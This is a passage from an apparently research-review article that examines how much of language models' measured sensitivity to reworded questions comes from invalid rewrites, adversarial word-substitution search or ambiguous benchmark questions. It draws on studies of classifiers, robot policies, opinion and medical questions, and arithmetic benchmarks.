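Cho and colleagues conclude from their repeated runs that randomness is not a major concern. Over ten runs, 62% of the flagged tests failed at least six times, but only 28% failed every time. Repeated failure doesn't prove that a fault is real. Among the false positives caused by a faulty change to the input, 46% failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. An invalid rewrite is still invalid on the tenth run, so repeating a test can't replace reading the rewrite.

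### Earlier audits of adversarial rewrites

Earlier audits mostly concern adversarial attacks, programs that alter a text until a model changes its answer. The models were classifiers, which only choose a label such as "positive" or "negative". Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, generated 8,000 altered texts using four techniques. Three of these search for word changes that make a model fail, and the fourth makes preset changes at random. Five classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, appeared to fail on 3,262 of the texts.

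The researchers took 500 of these apparent failures and asked three people to label each altered text. If most of them chose a different label from the original, the case counted as a false alarm, because the classifier had been judged against a label that no longer applied. The false alarm rate was 44%. In one altered film review, "a frustrating patchwork" had become "a sparkling patchwork", but the expected label was still "negative".

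The readers also rated whether each altered text kept the original meaning, and judged that 71% did not. If a rewrite only has to keep the correct answer, 56% of the sampled failures still count, compared with 29% if it has to keep the meaning. At least 27% of the cases therefore changed the meaning without changing the correct label.

Huang and colleagues write that only 1,435 of the 8,000 texts triggered real errors, but that number is 44% of 3,262, so it is the number of false alarms. The number of real errors would be about 1,830, though this is approximate because the sample contained 100 cases from each dataset regardless of how many failures the dataset had produced.

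They also built an automatic filter that scores how similar the two texts are and how natural the altered one sounds. Among the cases the filter selected, the share of reported failures that were false alarms fell from 44% to 26%.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when an attack must preserve meaning and grammar in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Human judges rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that an altered text kept its original meaning. Texts altered by TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms, averaged 3.28, where 3 meant "not sure" and 4 meant "agree". In one case, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling".

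The researchers then raised the attack's minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole texts, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4, and the share of texts on which the attack succeeded fell sharply.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules |
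|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (film review sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does a statement follow?) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (does a statement follow?) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Between 6% and 16% of the original success rate remains, depending on the dataset. The other 84% to 94% of the original successes were not necessarily invalid, because a threshold strict enough to block most bad replacements also blocks many good ones, and an attack with fewer permitted replacements has fewer chances to find a real weakness. The meaning rules caused nearly all of the drop. When Morris and colleagues removed only the grammar checker, the success rate rose by less than two percentage points, but removing only the rule on similar words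 raised it to between 53% and 87%.

Some failures remained even under the strict rules. In one, a reviewer advised people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Replacing "film" with "films" changed the classifier's prediction, although the reviewer's opinion was just as negative as before.

Two later studies had similar results. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used adversarial attacks to build the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* and discarded around 90% of the candidate examples on several tasks. For *How Do Humans Perceive Adversarial Text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people, who labelled 71.86% of altered texts correctly.

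The 2023 study also includes a baseline: people agreed with the official label on 88.78% of the original texts. Because they disagreed on about 11% of unaltered texts, the alterations explain only about 17 points of the 28% error rate. The 44% from Huang and colleagues has no such baseline, and some of those false alarms may be texts whose label readers would have rejected even before the alteration.

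### Why a search finds so many invalid rewrites

An ordinary paraphrase test uses rewrites written before anyone sees the model's answers, and most of them leave the answer unchanged. An adversarial attack keeps trying changes until the answer changes, so it returns only rewrites that change the answer. The attack's share of invalid rewrites is therefore more fairly compared with the share among ordinary rewrites that changed the answer. It is not comparable with the share among all ordinary rewrites.

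Even then, the attack will usually have more invalid cases, because it tries the most rewrites on the questions where the model is most reliable. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 5% of all possible rewrites are invalid, and 40% of those invalid rewrites change the answer. The model is fragile on half of the questions, where 30% of valid rewrites change its answer, while no valid rewrite changes its answer on the other half.

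With one rewrite per question, the test produces about 20 false answer changes and 143 real ones, so 12% are false. Now suppose an attack tries up to 100 rewrites of each question and stops at the first answer change. It succeeds on nearly all of the 500 fragile questions, and about 33 of those successes are false. It also succeeds on about 434 of the 500 solid questions, and all of those successes are false. In total, 467 of the 934 successes, or 50%, are false, even though the model and the quality of the rewrites have not changed.

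A hundred attempts is not extreme. On the MR dataset, TextFooler queried the classifier an average of 77 times per text, and another attack that Morris and colleagues tested averaged more than 3,000 queries.

Real attacks also produce worse rewrites than those assumed in this example. TextFooler first changes the words that most affect the classifier's decision. In a film review these are often words like "riveting", which carry the reviewer's opinion, so replacing them is especially likely to change the correct label. If one replacement doesn't change the classifier's decision, the attack replaces another word, and the text drifts further from the original. A similarity threshold limits this drift, but the attack can still use any bad replacement that passes it.

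For these reasons, the 44% from Huang and colleagues and the 90% from *Adversarial GLUE* are probably too high for ordinary paraphrase tests of current models. The 38% from Cho and colleagues is a closer guide, since they applied each change without searching for failures. But they also used an unchecked rewriting model, compared free-text answers crudely and included many changes that aren't paraphrases. A newer test with better rewrites should have fewer invalid ones, but if its models are also more consistent, the share of flagged answer changes that are false may not be lower.

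Some newer tests do the search while training the rewriting model. Yu and colleagues, for example, rewarded theirs for causing wrong answers. The problem can therefore arise even if the tester uses only one rewrite per question.

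## How far does the measured rate fall when suspect rewrites are removed?

Testers can remove the suspect rewrites and recalculate each model's inconsistency rate, instead of reading a sample of answer changes. In the broadest comparison of this kind, the rate barely changed for the weakest models but fell by a quarter to a half for most of the strongest ones.

### A second judge for school arithmetic

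Faghih and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, to generate the rewrites and to judge them. As the judge, it assessed whether two questions were interchangeable, carried the same assumptions and could have the same answer. A much smaller model then checked whether each question followed from the other, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that scored below 0.75 in either direction.

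A model that misreads a question while rewriting it may misread it again while judging the rewrite. Human agreement with the filter was lowest on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, so GSM8K was a good choice for a stricter test. Faghih and colleagues kept a GSM8K rewrite only if a second judge also accepted it, and they ran this test once with GPT-5 as the second judge and once with GPT-5.4-mini.

GPT-5 rejected about 14% of the rewrites that had passed the first filter, which reduced the average number per question from 8.44 to 7.30. GPT-5.4-mini rejected about 48%, which reduced the average to 4.37.

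The table gives the mismatch rates. Each surviving share is the stricter rate divided by the original one, and these shares are not in the paper.

| Model | First filter | With GPT-5 | Surviving share | With GPT-5.4-mini | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% | 51% | 2.18% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.08% | 72% | 2.69% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% | 64% | 2.67% | 86% |
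| Qwen-3 14B | 3.29% | 2.82% | 86% | 3.17% | 96% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.12% | 2.91% | 71% | 2.69% | 65% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 4.78% | 4.17% | 87% | 4.12% | 86% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 5.67% | 5.14% | 91% | 5.34% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 6.13% | 5.45% | 89% | 6.69% | 109% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 10.64% | 9.51% | 89% | 9.36% | 88% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 11.40% | 10.77% | 94% | 10.50% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 12.77% | 101% | 11.56% | 91% |
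| Llama-3 8B | 13.68% | 13.10% | 96% | 12.62% | 92% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70% | 18.78% | 106% | 19.15% | 108% |
| Phi-1.5 | 18.31% | 17.71% | 97% | 19.12% | 104% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.34% | 22.53% | 101% | 23.14% | 104% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings are "not artifacts of loosely constrained paraphrases". This is clearly right for the weaker models but only partly right for the strongest. Mistral 7B gives a different result on more than a fifth of the questions whichever filter they use. Filtering with GPT-5 as the second judge cuts the mismatch rate by 36% for GPT-4.1 and by 49% for GPT-4.1-mini, though some inconsistency remains in every case.

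The drop in percentage points doesn't differ much between weak and strong models. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the rate fell by roughly 0.5 to 1.3 points for twelve of the fifteen models. A drop of that size is a much larger share of a 3% rate than of a 14% rate.

### How reliable the drop is for strong models

The strong models' rates rest on very few questions. GPT-4.1's original 3.09% is 30 questions out of 970, and GPT-4.1-mini's 2.66% is 26 out of 979. If about as many questions remained after the stricter filtering, the new counts are 19 and 13. If GPT-4.1's 19 were all among its original 30, then 63% remained, with a margin of error of about ±17 points. The drops for GPT-4o and Qwen-3 32B add some support, but less than independent tests would, because all four models answered rewrites of the same questions.

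The size of the drop also depends on the second judge. GPT-5.4-mini rejected more than three times as many rewrites as GPT-5, yet GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell only to 86% of its original value with GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, compared with 64% with GPT-5. If both judges had mainly removed invalid rewrites, the one that removed more should have lowered the rate at least as much. GPT-5.4-mini probably rejected many valid rewrites, though some of the difference may be chance because there were so few questions.

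GPT-5 may have rejected many valid rewrites too. Human agreement on GSM8K rose from 92.4% to about 97.7% under stricter filtering. Suppose the second figure is for the GPT-5 version and both figures measure the share of accepted rewrites that were valid. Then out of 1,000 rewrites that passed the first filter, 76 would be invalid. GPT-5 would remove 135, and about 20 of the remaining 865 would be invalid, so it would have removed about 56 invalid rewrites and 79 valid ones. If those valid rewrites were the ones that differed most from the original wording, part of the drop comes from discarding real brittleness, and the surviving shares in the table are too low.

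Removing rewrites can also change the mismatch rate simply because fewer votes count towards the majority. Suppose a model gets the original question right but has a 60% chance of getting each rewrite wrong. The majority answer, counting the original, is wrong 59% of the time with eight rewrites and 48% of the time with four. If the chance of getting each rewrite wrong is 20%, those figures become 1% and 3%. A smaller set therefore lowers the mismatch rate on questions where most rewrites fail and raises it where few do. This may be why some weak models have slightly higher rates under GPT-5.4-mini than under the first filter.

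Faghih and colleagues could have measured the effect of having fewer rewrites by discarding the same number at random and recalculating the rate, but they report no such comparison. The weak models are a rough substitute, and their rates hardly changed when GPT-5's filtering cut the average from about eight rewrites to about seven. Having fewer rewrites therefore probably explains little of the drop in that version.

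Scattered invalid rewrites rarely change a majority vote, so the drop for GPT-4.1 suggests that GPT-5 found questions where several rewrites shared a mistake or the vote was close. The any-change rate would probably fall further, but Faghih and colleagues give no filtered figures for it. They do show in a chart that the gap between best-case and worst-case accuracy stays large under all three filters.

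The mismatch rates are a safer basis for these comparisons than the paper's accuracy changes. For the first filter, the paper reports in one place that replacing the original result with the majority result raises GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.51 points, and in another that it raises it by 3.19 points. The mismatch rates are the same in both places.

### Robot instructions that one person relabelled

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, used a human judge instead of a second model. They tested policies, programs that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The tests used the LIBERO simulator, which has four suites of ten tasks each. The policies had learned each task from a single wording of its instruction, so any rewording was new.

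The drop from a rewrite is the success rate with the original instruction minus the success rate with the rewrite. Because this is a difference in accuracy, gains and losses can cancel. On the LIBERO-Goal suite, OpenVLA, an early policy, succeeded 76.0% of the time with the original instructions and 39.2% with rewrites, a drop of 36.8 points. A stronger version, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 100% to 89.6%, a drop of 10.4 points.

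Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewrites, and Claude Sonnet 5 was told to reject any rewrite unless a competent robot following it would do exactly what it would do under the original instruction in every situation. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected about 6%, including one that changed placing an object carefully to dropping it. From the rewrites that passed, the researchers chose those that differed most from one another.

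One author then read the 240 rewrites that the policies had received in the tests and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. The author did not see which suite or kind of rewording each rewrite came from, but knew the study's hypotheses and recorded no reasons for the judgments.

Part of this high figure may be due to the researchers selecting the most varied rewrites, which are also likely to include those that strayed furthest from the original. The author may also have been strict in labelling them. For example, one instruction is to pick up the black bowl between a plate and a small dish and place it on the plate. One rewrite of it states that there is a bowl there and that "its new spot is on the plate". Most people would understand this as a request, but a strict reader could call it a description. The paper doesn't report how the author labelled it.

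Other evidence also suggests that language models and people grade paraphrases differently. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate paraphrases on the same five-point scale as their three annotators, and the rank correlation between its ratings and the average human rating was 0.447, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation would probably have been higher if the paraphrases had varied more in quality, since almost all the human ratings were 4 or 5.

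Li and colleagues recalculated the performance drops using only the test runs, or episodes, whose rewrite the author had judged equivalent. The table covers the cases where a rewrite caused a clear drop before this filtering, and it includes a third policy, π0.5, which has a different design. The surviving share is again the recalculated drop divided by the original one.

| Policy | Suite | Cost, all rewrites | Cost, equivalent rewrites | Episodes kept | Surviving share |
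|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Goal | 36.8 points | 31.8 points | 198 of 250 | 86% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 10.4 points | 8.6 points | 198 of 250 | 83% |
| π0.5 | Goal | 7.2 points | 7.1 points | 198 of 250 | 99% |
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 38.0 points | 35.7 points | 143 of 250 | 94% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 15.6 points | 15.4 points | 143 of 250 | 99% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 19.0 points | 19.6 points | 56 of 100 | 103% |

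Rewrites clearly hurt the two stronger policies only on LIBERO-Goal, because on the other suites they could often succeed without using the instruction. When Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for a different task, it still completed the original task 96% of the time on the Object suite and 74% on Spatial, but never on Goal. Goal's ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction shows which task is meant. A policy that ignores its instructions will seem robust to valid and invalid rewrites alike, which makes Goal the most informative suite for this comparison.

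On Goal, rewrites that changed the task did more harm than equivalent ones, lowering success by 55.8 points for OpenVLA and 17.3 for OpenVLA-OFT. Counting lost successes gives a lower figure than the table does for the share of the loss that remains without them. Rewording reduced OpenVLA's successes by a net 92 in 250 episodes, with 63 lost to equivalent rewrites and 29 to the others. Removing the task-changing rewrites therefore leaves 68% of the lost successes, compared with 86% of the rate. For OpenVLA-OFT, it leaves 17 of 26 lost successes, or 65%, compared with 83% of the rate.

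Removing a third of the rewrites changed the rate so little because OpenVLA also fails on a large share of valid ones. Across 210 rewrites from all the suites, Li and colleagues found no correlation between the author's label and how much a rewrite hurt OpenVLA's performance. Performance fell less when the wording was closer to the original, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.47 depending on the measure of similarity. This is consistent with a policy that reacts to wording more than to meaning, although the effect of each rewrite was measured over only about eight episodes.

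All these results depend on one person's judgment of which rewrites are equivalent. If a second annotator accepted half of the 78 rejected rewrites, the set of equivalent rewrites would change, and so would the results. With only one annotator, there is no way to measure how much two careful readers would disagree.

Li and colleagues also warn that their comparison is not an equivalence test. Every recalculated performance drop lies inside the original 95% confidence interval, but those intervals are wide. For OpenVLA-OFT on Goal, the interval runs from 6.8 to 14.4 points, so a recalculated drop of 6.8 points would still have been inside it, despite being only 65% of the original drop. An equivalence test would require setting a limit in advance, such as one point, and showing that the true difference is smaller. With 250 episodes per condition, this study could not have shown that for most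 policies.

Rewrites like these can do more harm in training than in testing. After Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA on reworded instructions, rewording no longer lowered its performance on the Spatial suite. The retrained policy lost only 1.9 points on rewrites that the author had judged to change the task. It may have learned to ignore real changes to the task, or the author's labels may have been too strict. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data.

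### Opinion questions with every rewrite checked

A tester can also have a person check every rewrite before the test, instead of removing suspect ones afterwards. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, did this for 200 opinion questions on topics such as technology, work and education. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and five rewrites of each. One author then read all 1,000 rewrites and corrected or replaced the roughly 7% whose meaning had drifted.

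Alhetelah and Ahmad had five models answer every question with "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at a temperature of zero. They then measured the share of answers to the rewrites that matched the majority answer for the same question. This share was about 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, slightly lower for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lower still for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Even though a person had approved every rewrite, roughly one answer in ten differed from the majority in the three most consistent models.

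This rate is per rewrite, and the share of questions affected is larger. If 10% of the answers differ from the majority, there is on average one such answer for every two questions. That would affect half of the questions if none had more than one such answer, or a quarter if such answers came in pairs. The study doesn't give results for the uncorrected rewrites, so we can't use it to calculate how much of the measured inconsistency remains after correction.

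The check may also have been lenient. One original question asks whether higher education should be provided at no cost to students. One approved rewrite asks about publicly funded college education for all citizens, and another asks whether governments should eliminate university tuition fees. Someone could support abolishing tuition fees without wanting the state to cover students' rent and books, or support public funding and still want students to pay a small fee. A model that answers these questions differently may be responding to real differences in meaning, so some of the remaining 10% probably comes from invalid rewrites. Some may also come from the original questions, since opinion questions often have more than one defensible answer.

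A model can be highly consistent without responding to the question. Alhetelah and Ahmad also calculated Cohen's kappa between each model's answers to the originals and to the rewrites. It was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three most consistent models but only about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if a model gives nearly every question the same answer. If a model answered "Yes" 90% of the time, its answers to the originals and rewrites would match 82% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.31 would correspond to about 88% agreement.

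### Medical questions without a validated subset

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. In their first results, from six models and two collections of X-rays, between 8% and 58% of questions had at least one rewrite that changed the answer. After filtering the rewrites with an LLM judge, they reported rates from 3% to 37% for nine models and three collections.

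The difference between these ranges does not measure how much the filter removed, because the models and X-ray collections changed and the later range counts individual rewrites instead of questions. Changing the unit can have a large effect by itself. On one collection, MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 15.6% of the questions but on only 4.8% of the pairs of an original question and a rewrite.

Sadanandan and Behzadan did not recalculate the rates using only rewrites that people had validated, and they name the lack of formal human review as a limitation. Two annotators did read 100 pairs, but only to help set the threshold for an automatic similarity score. That score can't replace a human check, because its average was nearly the same for pairs where the answer changed (0.966) and pairs where it did not (0.969).

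A human check would matter most for rewrites that changed how a question framed the presence or absence of a finding, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" These rewrites changed the answer 39.4% of the time, compared with 7% to 10% for the other kinds. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the two framings as equivalent, but a radiologist might see a possible sign of a collapsed lung without concluding that the lung had collapsed.

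These rewrites make up 18% of the filtered set. If the same rates applied to that set, these rewrites would cause about half of all answer changes, and removing them would lower the rate per rewrite from about 14% to about 8%. About 60% of the measured rate would then remain, even if every other rewrite was valid.

An experiment on MedGemma-4B suggests that some of these changes are still brittleness. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a signal inside the model that was strong for formal questions, such as "Is cardiomegaly present?", and weak for casual ones. It was almost absent for "Big heart?", which asks about the same condition. When they switched the signal off, the share of questions with a changed answer fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Switching off a different signal of similar strength had almost no effect. The share fell most among rewrites that changed the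 framing of presence or absence, so at least some of those answer changes seem to come from the tone of the question.

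## How many answer changes come from ambiguous questions?

Even if every rewrite in a test is valid, some answers will change because the original question was unclear. Many benchmark questions are ambiguous, and models' answers tend to vary more on them. But the closest studies measured accuracy, or how much answers vary when the same wording is repeated, so the share of answer changes caused by ambiguity is unknown. Results from one older model suggest that ambiguity causes anywhere from none to just over a third of the variation.

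### Two ways ambiguity can change an answer

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When did the series The Office end?" The British series ended in 2003 and the American one in 2013, so either year is a defensible answer.

A rewrite can pick one meaning of an ambiguous question, for example by asking when the American series ended. A model that answers 2003 to the original and 2013 to the rewrite is right both times. The rewrite is narrower than the original, so a careful check should reject it as invalid.

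A rewrite can also leave both readings open, as in "In what year did The Office finish?" If a model answers 2003 to one wording and 2013 to the other, comparing the two wordings won't reveal the cause, because both have the same ambiguity. Even the strict standard that Faghih and colleagues used would accept this pair. To catch this case, the tester has to check whether the original question, on its own, has more than one good answer.

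### How common ambiguous questions are

The main collection of questions labelled for ambiguity is AmbigQA, a 2020 benchmark built from questions that people typed into a search engine. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) drew 1,000 of its questions at random. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, averaging 4.3 readings each. Many of these readings are subtle, and some become apparent only after reading Wikipedia, as the AmbigQA paper acknowledges.

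*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) used the small model Qwen3-4B to flag questions that a reader can't interpret without more information. The model flagged 15.9% of questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% from FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. These shares are rough, because the model's labels matched expert labels on only 77% of a test set. If it wrongly flagged 10% of clear questions, more than half of the TriviaQA questions it flagged would actually be clear.

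The same study tested how much scores change when a rewrite makes a flagged question specific. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote the flagged questions, and each then answered the other's rewrites. On flagged questions from Natural Questions, the search-engine collection behind AmbigQA, GPT-4o's score rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. This gain is an upper limit because the rewriting models could see the correct answers. In an ordinary paraphrase test, the rewriting model usually can't see them, but if it adds a country or a year, it can still make the answer more or less likely to match the answer key.

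### Unclear instructions

An instruction can be ambiguous too. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts per task with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. For film reviews, one minimal prompt gave the review followed by "All in all, the film was", which a model could sensibly complete with "long" instead of "negative" or "positive". An instruction prompt asked for the sentiment and allowed only those two answers.

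The study tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each came in a base version, which continues text, and a version trained to follow instructions. On four multiple-choice datasets, the spread in accuracy across prompts averaged 20–30% for minimal prompts and 2–3% for instruction prompts. Instruction prompts thus cut the spread by about 90%, while average accuracy rose by only about 3%.

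Clear instructions did not always help. On AG News, where the task is to name the topic of a news story, they lowered accuracy for every model. They also sometimes increased the spread, mostly for the base versions of models. Adding two worked examples for each possible answer reduced the spread more reliably.

Part of the improvement on multiple-choice questions may instead come from the instruction prompts being more alike. All ten end with "Answer:", compared with two of the ten minimal prompts. The ending matters because the main measure compares how likely each option letter is to come next. After "I think it is", the most likely continuation may be the answer in words, which leaves every letter with a tiny probability. For minimal prompts, Pecher and colleagues found label probabilities as low as 10⁻³¹. They describe decisions based on such values as more or less random, so some of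 the spread reflects the answer format.

Pecher and colleagues reworded only the prompt around each question or text, and they changed whole prompts without testing small changes of wording. Their results show that vague instructions can cause large swings in accuracy, but not that models are stable when a clear question is reworded. Pecher and colleagues note that studies with well-specified prompts have also found large effects, though often from larger changes.

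### Consistent answers to unclear tasks

Ambiguity doesn't always make answers vary. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, using programming tasks whose descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They gave each description to a model ten times at a temperature of 0.8 and ran the resulting programs on the same inputs. They counted two programs as indistinguishable if their outputs matched on every input, and measured inconsistency as the probability that two randomly chosen programs would give different outputs on a random input.

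Underspecified descriptions raised average inconsistency by a factor of 2.79 over the original tasks. That factor probably applies only to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model covered in the accompanying chart. But all ten programs were indistinguishable for a large share of the underspecified tasks, as the table shows.

| Underspecified tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
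| MBPP, ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| HumanEval | 86.6% | 76.2% | 89.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 53.3% | 44.5% |

The range is 50.3% to 73.0% for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and is wider across all three benchmarks. One original MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a program that returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number.

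Ten samples can miss some variation. Increasing the number to 25 lowered the share for ambiguous MBPP tasks from 73.0% to 23.8% for Qwen3-32B, but only from 59.8% to 52.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Richter and Papadakis also repeated each description word for word, and rewording might make a model switch readings more often than repetition does.

Because ambiguity raises inconsistency on average, a benchmark with many unclear questions will make models look more brittle than they are. But models can also answer ambiguous questions consistently, so dropping every question with varied answers doesn't remove all the ambiguous ones. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are ambiguous, and a model gives consistent answers to 60% of the ambiguous questions and 80% of the clear ones. After the questions with varied answers are dropped, 43% of those left are still ambiguous. This also removes the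 clear questions that the model answered inconsistently, which are evidence of the brittleness the test was meant to measure.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) classes a question as inherently ambiguous if models keep choosing the same wrong answer across its paraphrases. By this test, 60–75% of the questions are ambiguous, depending on the model. But a model with a firm misconception would also repeat the same wrong answer, so this share is weak evidence that the questions are ambiguous.

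### Variation on clear and ambiguous questions

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers from GPT-3.5 for each of 200 AmbigQA questions. They measured variation by entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as the answers differ more. Average entropy was 0.24 for clear questions and 0.47 for ambiguous ones.

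These averages allow a rough estimate. If 57.5% of questions are ambiguous, as in Su and Cardie's sample, ambiguous questions account for 73% of the total variation in answers. Ambiguity itself causes less than that, because the answers would still vary somewhat if someone clarified the questions. If they then varied as much as the answers to clear questions, ambiguity would cause 36% of the total.

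That figure could easily be too high. Ambiguous questions may also be harder, so some of the extra variation could come from missing knowledge. When Hou and colleagues varied the worked examples placed before each question, the pattern reversed: average entropy was 0.50 for clear questions and 0.41 for ambiguous ones. By the same calculation, ambiguity would explain none of that variation. Changing the worked examples is arguably closer to rewording than repeating a prompt is, but neither experiment reworded the question.

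Variation is also a poor guide to which questions are ambiguous. When one ambiguous and one clear question are picked at random, GPT-3.5's answers vary more on the ambiguous one only 54.9% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. Since average entropy in the GPT-3.5 study nearly doubled for ambiguous questions, a minority of them probably produced most of the extra variation. One possible reason, according to *MAQA* (2024), is that most AmbigQA questions, even ambiguous ones, ask for a single answer.

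To separate ambiguity from other causes, Hou and colleagues clarify the question before asking it. For "Who is the president of this country?", one model writes several clarifications that each name a country, and the tested model answers the question several times with each. The total variation then splits into two parts:

total entropy = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy within each clarification.

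If a question doesn't specify a country, and the model always gives the same answer for a given country but different answers for different countries, all the variation comes from ambiguity. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, the variation attributed to ambiguity was higher for the ambiguous question in 71.7% of random pairs of one ambiguous and one unambiguous question. This rose to 89.8% with AmbigQA's own clarifications, but most benchmarks don't list the possible readings of each question.

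With this method, brittleness can look like ambiguity. As Nahum and colleagues point out, a model may answer differently after two clarifications that mean the same thing. The method can also miss real ambiguity if the model gives the same answer for every reading, perhaps because it has information about only one. Nahum and colleagues therefore compare the meanings of the clarifications instead of the answers. Over three benchmarks, their approach ranked the ambiguous question higher in 63.3% of pairs on average, compared with 60.9% for the best method based on answers. Even with recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither approach is accurate enough to remove ambiguous questions reliably.

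*Say It Another Way* (2025) comes closest to directly comparing how rewording affects ambiguous and clear questions. It uses BBQ, a test of social bias in which only some contexts contain the information needed to answer, and it reports the effect of paraphrases on each kind of context separately. For example, a formal style raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by about 9% in ambiguous contexts and lowered the instruction-trained version's accuracy by 4.73% in clear ones. But these figures are changes in accuracy rather than rates of answer changes, and they come from two different models. BBQ's ambiguous questions also have one correct answer, that the context doesn't contain enough information, so they are not ambiguous in the sense of having several good answers.

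### Benchmarks cleaned of flawed questions

Another approach is to remove flawed questions and count the errors that remain. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed, and corrected wrong answer keys.

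Removing 26 of 300 GSM8K questions and correcting one answer key reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the errors remained. The share that remained was 23% for SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, and 90% for a test of what pronouns refer to.

These are shares of wrong answers, and Vendrow and colleagues did not reword the questions. Still, their count gives a rough limit for the GSM8K results from Faghih and colleagues. The 26 flawed questions are 8.7% of the sample. If the same share of the questions that Faghih and colleagues used is flawed, those questions can explain at most 8.7 points of GPT-4.1's any-change rate of 15.05%. At least 6.4 points, or 42% of the rate, would then have other causes, including invalid rewrites, chance and brittleness.

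GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was only 3.09%, so flawed questions could explain all of it if the model gave mismatched answers to just over a third of those questions. That share seems high, but no result rules it out.

The share of flawed questions limits how much of the any-change rate they can explain. Vendrow and colleagues give a share of 5% for GSM8K in their introduction, which would leave at least 10 percentage points unexplained. However, their method misses any ambiguous question that every model reads the same way as the answer key, and a rewrite could still tip a model towards the other reading. Running a paraphrase test on the cleaned questions would show how much of the measured inconsistency disappears when the flawed ones are removed.

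### Is the model at fault?

Suppose a model answers 2003 to one wording of the question about The Office and 2013 to another, without mentioning that there were two series. People disagree about whether this makes the model unreliable.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues write that a model may be "legitimately uncertain" when a question has two plausible readings. In their example, the question is what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, and both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are accepted answers. Hou and colleagues argue that learning cannot remove this uncertainty, because the question lacks the information needed to resolve it. If each answer is right for some reading, counting the change as a failure attributes a defect in the question to the model. The same applies when a model alternates between two correct labels for the relation between two people.

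Training a model to avoid answer changes on ambiguous questions might not help users. A model could become perfectly consistent by always choosing the most popular reading, but its answers could be useless to someone who meant a different one. Models already lean towards the popular reading. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else. When asked for the date of birth of Boeing, the models never took the name to mean the company's founder.

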